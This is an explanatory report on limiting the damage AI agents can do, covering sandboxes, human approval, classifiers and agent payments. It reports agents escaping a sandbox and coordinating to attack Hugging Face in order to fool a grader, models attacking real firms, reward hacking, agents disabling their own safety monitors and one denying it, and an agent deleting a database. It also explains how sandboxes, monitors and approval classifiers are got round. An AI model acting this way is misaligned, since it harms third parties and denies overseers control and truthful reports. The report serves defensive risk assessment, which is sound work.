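Any of these rates, even 94.3 per cent, would be tolerable for an agent in a disposable virtual machine with no secrets or outside connections, because the owner can delete the machine and start again. If an agent reads public email and has access to patients' records, a 2 per cent chance of a leak would be too high for most clinics, because they could not get the records back. Many office agents fall in between. If one reads internal documents and only drafts text, attackers get few attempts and a person sees the result, so the rates for the best models seem tolerable. The same agent would need stricter limits if it also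 read web pages and could send messages.

These estimates all leave out overreach. Gray Swan's tracker includes a related test of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 4.1 per cent of cases, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to iAfrica. An agent that no outsider could hijack might still take such shortcuts with its owner's money or data.

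## Whether sandboxes hold against capable agents

An agent that takes shortcuts can do little harm with data it cannot reach. A sandbox is meant to keep data out of reach, and much of the advice on running agents safely assumes that it does. During 2026, several AI companies discovered that their agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' computers. Some had broken through a barrier, while others had used an internet connection left open by mistake.

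### How a sandbox limits damage

The model behind an agent usually runs outside the sandbox, on its developer's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandbox carries out the actions the model chooses, such as editing a presentation. Each of the four parts of a strict sandbox makes the agent less convenient to use.

| Part | What it stops | What it costs |
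|---|---|---|
| A container or virtual machine | Changes to the computer that hosts the agent | Someone has to copy in the files and programs the agent needs |
| A short list of permitted network addresses | Leaks to strangers and attacks on outside systems | The agent cannot read most of the web or download unlisted software |
| No real credentials | Actions in live accounts | The agent cannot finish work that needs those accounts |
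| State that the owner throws away after each run | Damage or planted instructions carrying over to the next run | The agent loses its notes and has to set up its tools again |

A virtual machine is a stronger sandbox than a container. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer that hosts it, so a flaw in the kernel can let an agent out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent also needs a flaw in the software that simulates the machine to escape. But virtual machines generally use more memory and start more slowly.

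Each address on the permitted list is a possible way out, as Anthropic's own domain was for Claude Cowork. Coding agents have a similar problem because they constantly need other people's software packages. An owner who doesn't want to open the whole internet to an agent can set up an internal service that downloads packages and passes them on. The agent then has no internet connection of its own, but it can send requests to a program that has one.

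Deleting a sandbox removes only what is inside it. If the agent can write to a shared service, anything it writes there stays available to the next agent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's sandboxes had such a package service in July 2026, when the company was testing several models on ExploitGym. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks asks an agent to attack a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately, but some of them used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

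Working at OpenAI's offices, METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through the package service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

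OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Once online, they also used passwords and access tokens that people had carelessly exposed on the internet, so keeping real credentials out of the sandbox did not prevent the agents from getting them.

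The agents had a narrow motive for the attack. The test's designers had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI (2026) at first described the attack as a search for test solutions, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check the records for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

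Unsolvable tasks seem to have strongly influenced agents' use of the message board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work on a problem.

The number of agents helps explain why the barrier failed. The formula for repeated hijack attempts also applies to escapes. If each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would find it would be about 86 per cent. An agent that found a way out could then tell the rest, which would have stayed inside in an ordinary sandbox.

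METR's account has limits. Its three researchers spent six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from the cases it notes.

### Missed warnings and the events of 19 July

OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. After a security alert on 27 June, staff found agents using the service to communicate, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

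The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. The responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and withdrew a password that many sandboxes had shared. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board, but the leaders of the response did not realise how important the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents had internet access and a new message board.

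Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, 12 days after they had got back online. Those 12 days count as "hours until someone stops it" in the formula for worst-case loss. The most damaging stage of the attack took less than a day.

By then agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July some of them used a publicly known flaw in the operating system to escape a container and take control of the computer running it. In a separate test on the same day, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to gain administrator access again. The keys and code were still there because OpenAI had deleted the earlier sandboxes but not the storage they shared.

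The agents gained full control of a group of research computers that supported OpenAI's virtual machines, and created connections that may have exposed part of this internal system to the internet. METR's investigation did not cover these events. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a later account from OpenAI, in which five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Unusual activity triggered an alert that day, and OpenAI began shutting the tests down. OpenAI says neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the one on its own computers affected customers' data.

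### Claude models on an open connection

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during security tests. The same outside partner had built all of the tests. In each one, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

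| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that the internet was simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
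| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped when it realised it was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |

The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its agents did, and announced three incidents on 30 July. That search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident occurred in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which an automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found no other case as serious. The first search was incomplete because Anthropic did not know which of its tests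 had been online, and the incidents themselves happened for the same reason.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. By September it had changed its view, and it now describes the models as reckless, meaning willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and as biased in how they interpreted the evidence that the internet was real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no coordination between agents.

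Experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript support the finding of recklessness. Anthropic restarted the model at various points in it, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since that model continued the attack in most reruns.

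Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply to real systems, because the newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

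An important difference from the OpenAI case is that nothing was concealed here. METR found that the agents in the ExploitGym tests had researched how to alter their own records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made some commands look like others, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors relied on. An owner who needs to know what happened in a sandbox should therefore keep the logs somewhere the agent cannot write to.

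Most of what the public knows about the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, which has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. METR's November report on Anthropic covered how AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the investigation of the hacking incidents is separate.

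### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a related problem in July, but it had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI (2026) explains that the agents were allowed to attack only a set of simulated networks. Their instructions named the networks and listed some forbidden systems, but did not cover how they could use the internet.

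The Institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which, among other things, registered accounts with outside companies and used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. The other 17 involved another company's models. Anthropic has confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the Institute's testing.

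The evaluation began on 25 July. Three days later, the Institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. That is a much better response than OpenAI's, but the agents still had up to three days before detection.

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

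### Open boundaries and broken ones

Counting these incidents together overstates the evidence against sandboxes. In Anthropic's four incidents, the Claude models did not defeat a sandbox, because nothing blocked their access to the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI's agents, however, did defeat a sandbox. When an agent tried to reach the internet directly on 9 July, the network controls blocked it as designed, but it then got out through the package service.

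An open boundary is the easier problem to fix, because the owner can test for it. Before each run, someone can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify their isolation before every evaluation. The company admits that it had largely relied on the configuration of the environment as its only layer of defence, without a reliable process for checking it.

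Checking the configuration would not have revealed the flaw that OpenAI's agents used, because neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about it. The owner can have the model itself look for such flaws first. Anthropic asks partners to let the model under test try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A supervised trial may still miss flaws that thousands of agents find over several days.

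The other remedy is to add barriers that do not share a weakness. If two barriers each stop 99 out of 100 escape attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If the same flaw opens both, the second barrier adds no protection. OpenAI's agents could use one program, the package service, to get online, send messages and store stolen keys, so a flaw in it undermined several protections.

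OpenAI has since removed the service from the research sandboxes. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines, with network controls around each sandbox and a separate set around the whole group of computers. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying behaviour, and says the current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company acknowledged in July that stricter controls would slow its research.

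Among the cases with a known cause, more involved a sandbox left open by mistake than a model breaking out of one. Irregular, which runs security tests for OpenAI, had also left an environment connected to the internet by mistake, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional one. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to harm outside. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox. Breakouts may be rarer, but the one at OpenAI led to by far the largest attack.

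### What this means for ordinary sandboxes

Both companies object that these events are weak evidence about the agents their customers use. The models were taking offensive security tests, in which they were told to attack something, and the testers had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release.

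Good evidence supports this objection. OpenAI reran ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and the classifier in auto mode would have blocked two of them.

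Agents have also behaved this way outside security tests, during ordinary office work. The agent that first attacked OpenAI's package service, on 8 May, was trying to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents it could not open. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time. It had no tool for setting the time, so it took control of the computer and changed the record. Both were training runs without the safeguards of a product, but broken links and missing permissions are also common in real deployments. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted a database after a problem with its credentials.

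Agents have also weakened safeguards in real work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two internal coding jobs in October. In one, an agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. In the other, an agent removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied it. Neither agent escaped from a sandbox. OpenAI does not yet know whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring.

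The product safeguards also don't prevent every escape attempt, which matters most to a large provider. Suppose agents stuck on a task would try to escape their sandboxes one time in 50, and the safeguards reduce this to one time in 5,000. A company with a few agents might never see an attempt, but a provider whose agents got stuck a million times a day would see about 200 attempts a day and would need its sandboxes to stop them.

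Hijacking weakens the objection further, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can tell it to attack something, which an ordinary user does not do. The provider's filters may still block the attempt, but a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has only the filters it installs itself. OpenAI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Commercial sandboxes can also have flaws. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around their limits and use all of a user's permissions, and that OpenAI says it has fixed the problems in its products.

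The incidents therefore show what capable agents can do to a sandbox, but commercial agents will probably try it less often than the incidents suggest. Most ordinary sandboxes also lack the features that made the July attack so large, such as thousands of agents sharing one service and nearly unlimited time on unsolvable problems. For a single agent on a routine task, a configuration mistake is more likely to cause trouble than a new software flaw.

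An owner can estimate the worst-case loss twice, first assuming the sandbox holds and then assuming the agent escapes. For a coding agent on a rented virtual machine with no network access and only public code, both estimates are low. If the same agent runs in a container on a company server next to the customer database, the first estimate is still low, but the second includes the database. The second estimate should also include harm to third parties. OpenAI reported no loss of customer data in July, but Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, had to repair its production systems.

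## Whether human approval limits the damage

A sandbox does not protect the accounts and systems that an agent needs for its work. Many owners protect those by making the agent wait for a person's approval. A reviewer who refused every harmful request would prevent all the damage, however badly the agent behaved.

For human approval to limit the damage, the reviewer must get few enough requests to read each one, see what the action will do, have time to think, and be free to refuse. Ordinary approval prompts often give too little information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient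 is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published a large test of human approval in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

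Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

Human review added almost nothing to the classifier. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5 per cent), less than half their overall refusal rate. Using both checks together would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

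### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check, because the user can review the edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and if it decides to block, it reasons through the case more carefully. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent.

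The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the decision and planted text from reaching the classifier directly. The classifier judges whether the user authorised the specific action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code, the classifier should stop it from deleting the copies on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local ones.

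After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. According to Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation, auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users can also set rules that always force a prompt for certain commands. If the agent runs with no user present, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues.

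An agent that keeps trying could do damage before control returns to the user. If each dangerous command had an independent 11 per cent chance of getting through, an agent that tried three would get at least one through about 30 per cent of the time.

The classifier also does worse when the user's wishes are unclear. In March it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic found that it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the scope or risk of a task vague, and auto mode let through 81 per cent of the unsafe actions. More than a third of all the agent's changes were edits to project files, which skip the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70 per cent of the unsafe actions it reviewed.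 Ji and colleagues tested an early version on unusually ambiguous tasks, so ordinary miss rates should be much lower, but most edits to project files still skip the classifier.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so permission systems should not treat them as a lasting preference.

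Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4 per cent.

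Auto mode may not have caused this difference. Some users switch to manual approval when they work on production systems, as one engineer at Gusto does, and mistakes there do more damage. The sample also contains only flagged sessions, so neither figure is a rate across all sessions, and flagging may have worked differently in the two modes.

### Would reviewers with more at stake do better?

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results. The testers were working on someone else's test project, so a wrong click could not hurt them, and they may have been more prone to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when corrections took extra effort.

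People seem less likely to over-rely on an AI when they have a real stake in the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies and found that automation bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Several of the studies that found the bias used online crowd workers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice. A database's owner might therefore refuse far more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

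Developers' own accounts are less encouraging. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for other developers was 67 per cent, too close to show a real difference. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more of these approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The survey does not show how many of the approved actions were harmful.

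In two smaller experiments, people refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond its assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those that went beyond the task. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests.

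These participants had nothing at stake either, so low stakes alone cannot explain the 13.6 per cent. But they judged at most 18 actions, and between a third and a half of those were bad. Yan's study also described the actions in plain language. In real work, a harmful request may follow hundreds of harmless ones, and Anthropic's test is closer to those conditions.

Yan also tried a model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved 46 per cent of them. Some of these approvals may have been real choices, since one of the seven actions was buying $12 travel insurance. Still, a model that questions the right actions may not prevent them if a person makes the final decision.

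Better approval prompts reduce unsafe approvals, but they take longer to read. Hossain and colleagues showed some reviewers the user's original restriction, the agent's earlier steps and the combined effect of the action. These reviewers approved 24 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 55 per cent for those with an ordinary prompt. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, since a plain log of the same facts reduced approvals to 33 per cent. With the fuller prompt, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At that speed, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, and five would take less than three minutes.

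A clearer display can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

The comparison makes a strong case against asking people to approve a long stream of routine commands. But it does not show that the classifier is safe enough to replace careful review. As Willison pointed out, 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got past it.

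### Reviewing plans and finished work

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of requests for single actions. This suggests that people pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. However, the button for rejecting a plan lets the user keep planning and ask for changes, so many rejections may be requests for a different approach rather than responses to a dangerous plan.

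A plan also cannot show what the agent will do when something goes wrong. At PocketOS, a plan approved beforehand would probably not have mentioned deleting the production database. Approving a plan in Claude Code usually starts auto mode, which leaves the classifier to judge any departures from the plan. Plan approval is a stronger control in a system such as CaMeL, where the agent cannot add steps later.

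People can review the finished work instead, but they miss a lot that way too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code which still passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79 per cent of the time. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors.

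Late review is much safer when the changes have not yet taken effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that keeps the original files until the user accepts the agent's changes. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. Holding changes back cannot reverse a leak, so YoloFS also asks the user for permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

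### Which approvals set a limit

An owner can test an approval step by assuming that the reviewer approves everything. Preventing any damage that this would allow depends on the reviewer's attention, while other limits already rule out the rest.

| Approval | What a careful reviewer might catch | Damage possible if the reviewer always says yes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides when to ask | Mistakes the agent is unsure about | Anything within the agent's reach |
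| A prompt for every command | An obviously dangerous command | Anything within the agent's reach |
| A plan, followed by free execution | A bad approach | Anything within the agent's reach |
| File changes held until the user accepts them | Unwanted deletions and edits | Loss of the files, unless a separate backup exists |
| A single payment, with a cap set by the bank | A wrong recipient or amount | The cap times the number of payments |

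If the treasurer in charge of the $20 million account starts approving the agent's requests without reading them, a single transfer can empty it. If the bank rejects any transfer above $50,000 and any after the fourth in a day, the agent can lose at most $200,000 a day, whether or not the treasurer reads the requests. Reading them can reduce that loss further.

Without such a limit, approval only lowers the chance of damage, and only if the software enforces it. Claude Code's classifier enforces a boundary stated in conversation, such as "don't push", but the instruction can disappear when the system shortens a long conversation. Anthropic's documentation advises users who need a hard guarantee to write a rule that denies the action. Such a rule can still fail if it matches only the wording of a command. Zhong and colleagues note that an agent barred from the usual delete command can delete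 the same file with a line of Python. Removing the agent's permission to delete the file would block both methods.

Some actions, such as a major change to a live system, are necessary even though their potential damage can't be capped at an acceptable level. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is consistent with its study, which measured habitual clicking, not careful review of rare requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends making one named person responsible for each such decision, giving that person evidence they can check, and recording how often they approve without opening the evidence.

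An owner could also use Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request. A reviewer would have to refuse 29 in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they catch at least 90 per cent of such requests.

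## Agents that move money

Banks and payment services routinely refuse payments above a set amount, so financial losses are easier to cap than most other damage an agent can do. They are also measured in a single unit, so an owner can add them up and someone else can agree to cover them.

Agents are already common in finance, though mostly for work other than moving money. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a survey in which 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, and more than half of those were still running pilots. The firms use them for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. In its June draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, says that banks remain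 more cautious about using any AI for core financial decisions.

### Cards, wallets and company accounts

An agent can shop with a card, pay from a cryptocurrency wallet, or trade and manage cash for a firm. The table covers the case in which an attacker has complete control of the agent.

| Use | Worst-case loss | Can anyone reverse it? | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping with a card | The card's spending limit | Often, through a chargeback | The merchant or the card's issuer, if the customer's claim succeeds |
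| Paying from a cryptocurrency wallet | Everything in the wallet | Only if the recipient sends it back | The wallet's owner |
| Trading for a firm | Losses on the largest positions the broker allows, plus the cost of repeated trades | Rarely | The firm |
| Sending a firm's cash by bank transfer | The balance and any overdraft | Only if a bank acts before the money moves on | Usually the firm |

If a shopper gives an agent a card number that the bank limits to $500 a month, the worst-case loss is $500 a month, compared with perhaps $10,000 if the agent can use the shopper's whole credit line. The shopper can also dispute a payment through a chargeback, in which the card's issuer takes the money back from the merchant's bank, although the merchant can contest the claim. US law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50.

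That protection may not cover an agent's mistakes. If an agent books the wrong flight, the customer still authorised it to book flights, and the airline did nothing wrong. A hijack is harder to classify. US rules for debit cards generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave the card to the person who made it, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. How this applies to software is unclear. In PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use Trust and Identity to Build Agentic Commerce*, Visa's Alabede says liability is a question for later, once the industry agrees on the basics of identifying agents. According to the article, early use will probably be for purchases that people can reverse, such as gifts and travel.

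The simplest way to cap losses from an agent's wallet is to limit how much money the owner puts in it. A wallet holding $2,000 can lose at most $2,000, provided the agent cannot refill it or borrow against it, and has not given anyone else permission to withdraw from the owner's other funds.

Trading losses are harder to bound, because limiting the size of a position does not cap total losses. Suppose a broker lets an agent hold at most $1 million of shares. If the price falls by 10 per cent before anyone sells, the firm loses $100,000. The agent could also buy and sell the same shares repeatedly, losing the gap between the buying and selling price each time. If that gap is 0.05 per cent, 2,000 rounds would cost another $1 million without breaking the position limit. The firm therefore also needs a cap on total trading, or an automatic stop once losses reach a set amount.

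### How a signed mandate restricts an agent

A spending limit controls how much an agent can pay but not what it buys. A payment mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised, can restrict both. The signature shows who signed the record and whether anyone has changed it since, so a hijacked agent cannot raise the price limit in a mandate unless it has the user's signing key.

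Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, in September 2025. Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a pair of running shoes overnight, when they come back into stock. In AP2's original design, the purchase works roughly like this:

1. The user signs an intent mandate that names the shoes, a maximum price of $120 and an expiry date.
2. The agent searches the web, where it may read hostile text.
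3. A shop offers a basket and signs it, which fixes the items and the price.
4. The basket is checked against the intent mandate, and the purchase goes ahead only if the two match.
5. A payment mandate tells the card network and the issuer that an agent is buying and that the user is absent. The issuer can then approve or refuse the payment.

If the user is present, they sign the final basket instead, so the agent has no room to choose.

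If an instruction on a web page leads the agent to buy a $900 gift card, the basket fails the check because both the item and the price are wrong. If the page instead leads the agent to counterfeit shoes at $119, the basket passes. The mandate limits the possible loss to $120 rather than the card's whole credit line, and the user can try to recover that money through a chargeback.

This works only if something outside the agent makes the comparison in step 4. Someone also has to record that the mandate has been used, or the agent could present it to ten shops and spend $1,200. The user has to read the terms before signing, and people who approve requests out of habit may sign a mandate that is far too broad.

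The card networks have also worked on identifying agents. According to FStech's *Visa launches protocol for agentic commerce*, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets approved agents pass information to merchants, whose bot defences might otherwise block them. This helps merchants recognise an agent, but an approved agent keeps its approval if it is hijacked. In its *Response to Consultation* on the FSB's draft, Mastercard asks for credentials that belong to a named person or business, carry limited authority and can be revoked. Limiting an agent's authority does more to bound the loss than proving its identity.

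In *SoK*, an April 2026 survey of security in commerce by agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues describe AP2 as a proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. But they rate the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, as the most mature of the systems they compared. For services that charge by use, it lets an agent lock money in escrow and sign vouchers against it as it uses the service. If the agent cannot add money to the escrow, the session can cost no more than the amount locked up.

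### Final settlement on a blockchain

After a card payment, the merchant usually waits a day or more for the money, and the customer may have months to dispute the charge. Once a blockchain network has confirmed a transfer, only the recipient can send the money back. The companies that issue some digital currencies can freeze stolen tokens, but only before the thief exchanges them for something else.

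Many payment systems for agents settle payments with no built-in way to reverse them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) had warned that people may find an agent's actions difficult or impossible to undo. Tokenization Systems' *Response to Consultation* says that for payments this is "not a contingency but an architectural property", because the dominant scheme for agent payments has no chargeback.

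The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started, lets an agent pay a website without a person's approval. When the agent requests data, the site returns a machine-readable request for payment, and the agent pays and requests the data again. A hostile site can therefore set the price and the recipient, so the wallet needs its own limits on each payment and on the total. Without a limit on the total, a site could request a small payment thousands of times.

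Escrow can partly replace chargebacks. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed standard in which a client deposits the payment, a provider delivers the work and an evaluator decides whether to release the money. Its designers cited more than $3 million in payments between agents on one platform without escrow, an unaudited figure. The evaluator may itself be an agent, and an attacker who controls it can release money for work that nobody did. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX, whose protocol is also in the survey, described that protocol's escrow and dispute features as forthcoming.

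The survey identifies 12 ways a failure in one part of such a system can cause harm in another. For example, a prompt injection can end in a token transfer. Mao and colleagues treat some of the 12 as speculative because few incidents or experiments demonstrate them directly.

Agents with wallets have already lost money. In March 2025 AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent away about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. Its maintainer said an attacker had got into the agent's control dashboard and queued instructions. In February 2026 an experimental agent named Lobstar Wilde gave tokens nominally worth several hundred thousand dollars to a stranger who had asked for a small donation. Its developer said the agent had lost track of its holdings after a restart.

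Training a model to resist hidden instructions probably would not have prevented either loss. In the first case the attacker used the owner's controls, and in the second the agent appears to have gotten the amount wrong. A wallet that blocked transfers above $1,000 would have greatly reduced both losses, as long as neither the dashboard nor the agent could change that limit.

### The case for pricing and insuring the losses

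About 120 organisations and individuals commented on the FSB's draft, according to the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026). Visa's *Response to the Financial Stability Board's Consultation on Sound Practices* (2026) argues that regulators should not treat agents as high-risk by default. Visa would judge each agent by what it does and what its user has authorised. Mastercard accepts that human oversight is vital but doubts that firms could have a person review every purchase. It would combine human checks with automated ones.

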